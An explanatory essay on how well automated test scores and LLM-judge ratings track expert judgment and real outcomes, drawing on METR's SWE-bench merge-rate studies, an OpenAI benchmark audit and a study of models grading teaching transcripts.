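METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) reported a small study of 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches in detail and found none ready to merge. Only four of those had passed the tests, so the true share of passing patches that are ready to merge could still be as high as about 60%. But the reviewers estimated that those four needed an average of 26 minutes of further work, on tasks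 that had taken people an average of 1.3 hours. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

In March 2026, METR published a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from 12 open-source projects. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches addressed 95 issues and came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without knowing who or what had written it.

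The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches for the same issues, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably about details, since the maintainers rated about 85% of these patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model whose patches maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. All the human patches pass the automated tests, so the test scores need no adjustment. The automated scores were 34.9 points above the merge rates before the adjustment and 24.2 points above them afterwards, with a standard error of 2.7. Those two differences imply these approximate averages for the five models:

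| | Passed the tests | Maintainers would merge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the adjustment | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| After the adjustment | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

The unadjusted gap reflects how often these maintainers would have accepted the patches. The adjusted gap is the fairer measure of the models because it estimates how often their patches were as good as merged human work.

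### What the adjustment assumes

Dividing by 0.68 applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to the maintainers instead of the judge. It assumes that their sensitivity is 0.68, because they accepted 68% of the patches known to be mergeable, and that their specificity is 1, meaning they never accept a bad patch.

If maintainers wrongly accepted 5% of bad patches, the gap would be about 2 points larger. It would be smaller if mergeable AI patches were more often borderline than human ones, because maintainers would then reject more than 32% of them by mistake. It would also be smaller if maintainers recognised some of the human patches from their own projects and accepted them for that reason, a possibility METR raises.

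The standard error of 2.7 leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With 47 human patches, that figure has a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 81%, and across that range the gap goes from about 16 points to about 30. Including this uncertainty would raise the standard error to around 4 points, but the gap would still be clearly above zero.

Its size also varied by project: 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the study can't separate those projects' standards from how strictly each maintainer graded.

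### Merge decisions and the order of the models

In an appendix, METR estimated each model's time horizon under both kinds of grade, using the benchmark's estimates of how long each issue takes a person.

| Model | Time horizon by automated tests | Time horizon by merge decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
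| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first either way, but the next three models appear in the opposite order. For GPT-5, the likely reason is its code quality, which METR found substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. The exact order is uncertain because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. These estimates therefore extend beyond most of the data, and differences of a few minutes could be noise.

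The evidence on progress over time is weaker. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, which METR calls only weak evidence of a slower trend. If we count only models that were the best available at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points and the standard error rises to 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

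Even if merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, that wouldn't show that the tests were becoming less accurate for newer models. The published figures imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and that the adjusted merge rate for patches that passed the tests was about 58%. If that 58% had stayed constant, the overall merge rate would have risen by 16 points a year, which is 12 points less than test scores. The observed difference is slightly less than 12 points.

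### Patches that fail the tests

The maintainers did not review most of the patches that failed the automated tests. METR counted these as rejected, which assumes that the tests never fail a patch that a maintainer would merge. In the earlier study, all 11 failing patches that were reviewed also lacked correct core functionality, which supports the assumption. In the later study, maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for one issue, or 3.7%. But METR did not choose those patches at random, and one issue in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

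OpenAI's February 2026 audit of the same benchmark appears to contradict this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the 138 audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

The two figures differ mainly because of how the samples were chosen. OpenAI audited 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that models often failed to solve. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so flawed tests were bound to be common in that group. The 59.4% with flawed tests amount to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. OpenAI also checked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while the maintainers judged whether a particular failing patch was valid. A patch that fails a flawed test can still be wrong.

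The share of failures that are grading mistakes also depends on how strong the model is. Suppose that the tests for 16% of problems reject every correct solution, and that those problems are no harder than the rest. A model that truly solves half the problems will rightly fail the other half and will fail another 8% because of the tests, so 14% of its failures are grading mistakes. For a model that truly solves 80%, the share is 39%. An assumption that was reasonable for the models in the study, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, would be much less safe for today's models.

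The effect on the 24.2-point gap depends on how many failing patches the maintainers would have merged:

| Assumption about patches that failed the tests | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|
| Maintainers would merge none | 24 points |
| They would merge 3.7%, the rate in the small check | 22 points |
| All models failed the 16% of issues with flawed tests, and maintainers would merge those patches as often as passing ones | 15 points |
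| They would merge 19%, the top of the interval for the small check | 12 points |

The third row applies the rate from the full benchmark to METR's 95 issues, whose tests may have been better or worse than those for the other issues. The gap would disappear only if maintainers merged about 39% of failing patches, nearly the same share as for passing patches. So the tests were probably too lenient overall, though perhaps by much less than 24 points.

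### One attempt with one scaffold

METR does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. All the patches came from one scaffold, and the models had one attempt each, whereas the human patches were finished work, and people usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. Better prompts or other elicitation might fix many of the problems with style and project standards. The earlier study had similar limits, with a basic scaffold and only a few hours of work on its instructions.

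The review was also artificial. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally use, and the researchers told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. This could have made them more lenient, as could the instruction to ignore whether a patch included tests of its own. Maintainers' standards may also change as agents write and review more code.

The gap between the test score and the merge rate therefore depends as much on the condition as on the grader. For example, a scaffold that ran the project's style checks before submitting could raise the merge rate without changing the test score, and an evaluator who used only the tests would see no improvement.

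### Expert ratings and student learning

A maintainer predicts that a patch will be good for the project, and researchers can check this kind of prediction only if they know what happened afterwards. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) compares automated scores, expert ratings and a later outcome for the same mathematics classrooms in American primary schools. People taught the lessons, so the study tests automated graders and not AI teachers.

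Hardy and Kim had sixteen language models read lesson transcripts and rate the teaching on seven aspects, such as how well the teacher corrected students' mistakes. Trained experts had already rated the same lessons from video. Hardy and Kim used Kendall's tau to compare the models' ranking of the lessons with the experts' ranking and with an outcome measure, each teacher's value added. Value added is an estimate of how much more a teacher's students learned in a year than their earlier results and circumstances would predict.

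Models that matched the experts more closely did not match the learning gains more closely, and in many cases their scores were more negatively related to learning. The models agreed with one another more than with the experts. Combining them didn't help, and keeping only unanimous ratings or giving more weight to models that did better on a test of teaching knowledge often made the match with learning worse.

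A judge's agreement with experts guarantees surprisingly little about outcomes. If the judge correlates with the experts at $r_{je}$, and the experts correlate with the outcome at $r_{eo}$, the judge's own correlation with the outcome can be as low as

$$r_{je}\,r_{eo}-\sqrt{(1-r_{je}^2)(1-r_{eo}^2)}$$

With correlations of 0.80 and 0.30, the lower limit is −0.33. It would be above zero only if the judge's correlation with the experts exceeded 0.95. The lower limit is an extreme case, but it would apply if the judge matched the experts on everything except the aspects of teaching that help students learn.

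Hardy and Kim also analysed the squared difference between each automated score and the learning gain. They conclude that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounts for only 15% of its variation, so switching models is unlikely to fix the problem. The estimates behind this are imprecise. The share due to the prompt alone had a median of 2% but a 95% interval from 0 to 58%.

The experts watched videos while the models had only transcripts, so some of their disagreement may come from what transcripts leave out. Value added describes a teacher's whole year, while the automated scores describe part of one lesson. That mismatch pulls correlations towards zero, but wouldn't by itself make them consistently negative. The results are a good reason not to treat agreement with experts as proof that an automated score tracks learning, but they are much weaker evidence that the experts were wrong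 about good teaching. Some smaller or older models matched learning gains slightly better than others, but Hardy and Kim suspect that these models ignored the rubric and relied on superficial features that happened to go with higher gains.

### The case for expert grades

Outcomes have practical problems that expert grades mostly avoid. Experts can grade an output the day a model produces it, while value added takes a school year to measure. By then, the developer may have replaced the model. If a grade looks doubtful, another expert can grade the same output, but a class can't repeat the year with everything else unchanged to check a value-added result.

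Outside events also affect outcomes. Students may learn less because of illness or a change of school, and a good patch may go unused because the project drops the feature. Because of this noise, comparing systems by outcomes takes many more outputs than comparing them by expert grades. Suppose one scaffold's outputs are better by half a standard deviation, and the outcome correlates with quality at only 0.2. The difference in outcomes is then 0.1 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, the evaluator needs about 1,570 outputs from each scaffold. With expert grades that measured quality perfectly, the evaluator would need about 63. Real grades are noisier, but with a single expert whose grades have a reliability of 0.5, the evaluator would still need only about 126.

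Hardy and Kim know of only two datasets that combine classroom recordings, expert ratings and learning gains, and only one is public. Experts can also explain what is wrong with an output. The maintainers separated patches with poor style from patches that didn't solve the problem, and a record of which patches failed in use might not show either problem.

These are good reasons to use expert grades for routine evaluation, but they don't show that the grades predict outcomes. An expert who insists on documentation may be protecting the next developer, or enforcing a convention that matters less when agents maintain the code. Collecting grades from more experts in the same profession can't show which of these is true.

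### Three measures of the same outputs

A study that could tell them apart would collect automated scores, expert grades and outcomes for the same outputs from at least two scaffolds. For code, METR suggests comparing how long agents and people take to reach a finished patch. An evaluator could measure the minutes of human work each AI patch needs before it is ready to merge, which would be known within days. The evaluator could then check whether the project had to repair or remove the code in the next six months.

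The outputs would have to go into use, or a realistic trial, whatever grade they received. If maintainers merge only the patches they like, nobody learns whether the rejected ones would have performed well. Where using rejected work would be risky, developers could try it in a separate copy of the project.

The evaluator could then predict the outcome from both kinds of grade and the scaffold:

$$\text{outcome}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{automated}+\beta_2\,\text{expert}+\beta_3B$$

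where $B$ is 1 for the second scaffold and 0 for the first.

| Result | What it would mean for the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Expert grades predict the outcome, and automated scores add nothing | Correcting automated scores towards expert grades is justified |
| Automated scores predict the outcome, and expert grades add nothing | Correcting towards expert grades would make the scores worse |
| Both add something | A combination of the two is a better reference than either |
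| At equal grades, one scaffold's outputs do better in use | The grades miss something that differs between the scaffolds |
| Neither predicts the outcome | The grades are poor guides to this use, or the study is too small |

The fourth result would help show whether experts apply the same standard in every condition, which tests of measurement invariance have to assume. If patches with the same expert grade need 10 minutes of further work under one scaffold and 40 under the other, the grade does not mean the same thing for both. Several experts would need to grade each output, since noise in a single expert's grades could produce such a difference.

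Response sets would make the study even more useful. Among the outputs that experts said could reasonably pass or fail, the evaluator could compare those that passed under forced choice with those that failed. If the two groups do equally well in use, the forced grade was arbitrary, and a judge that graded those outputs the other way made no mistake. If the passes do better, the experts recognised a difference in quality that their rubric doesn't describe, and the next step is to identify it and write it down.
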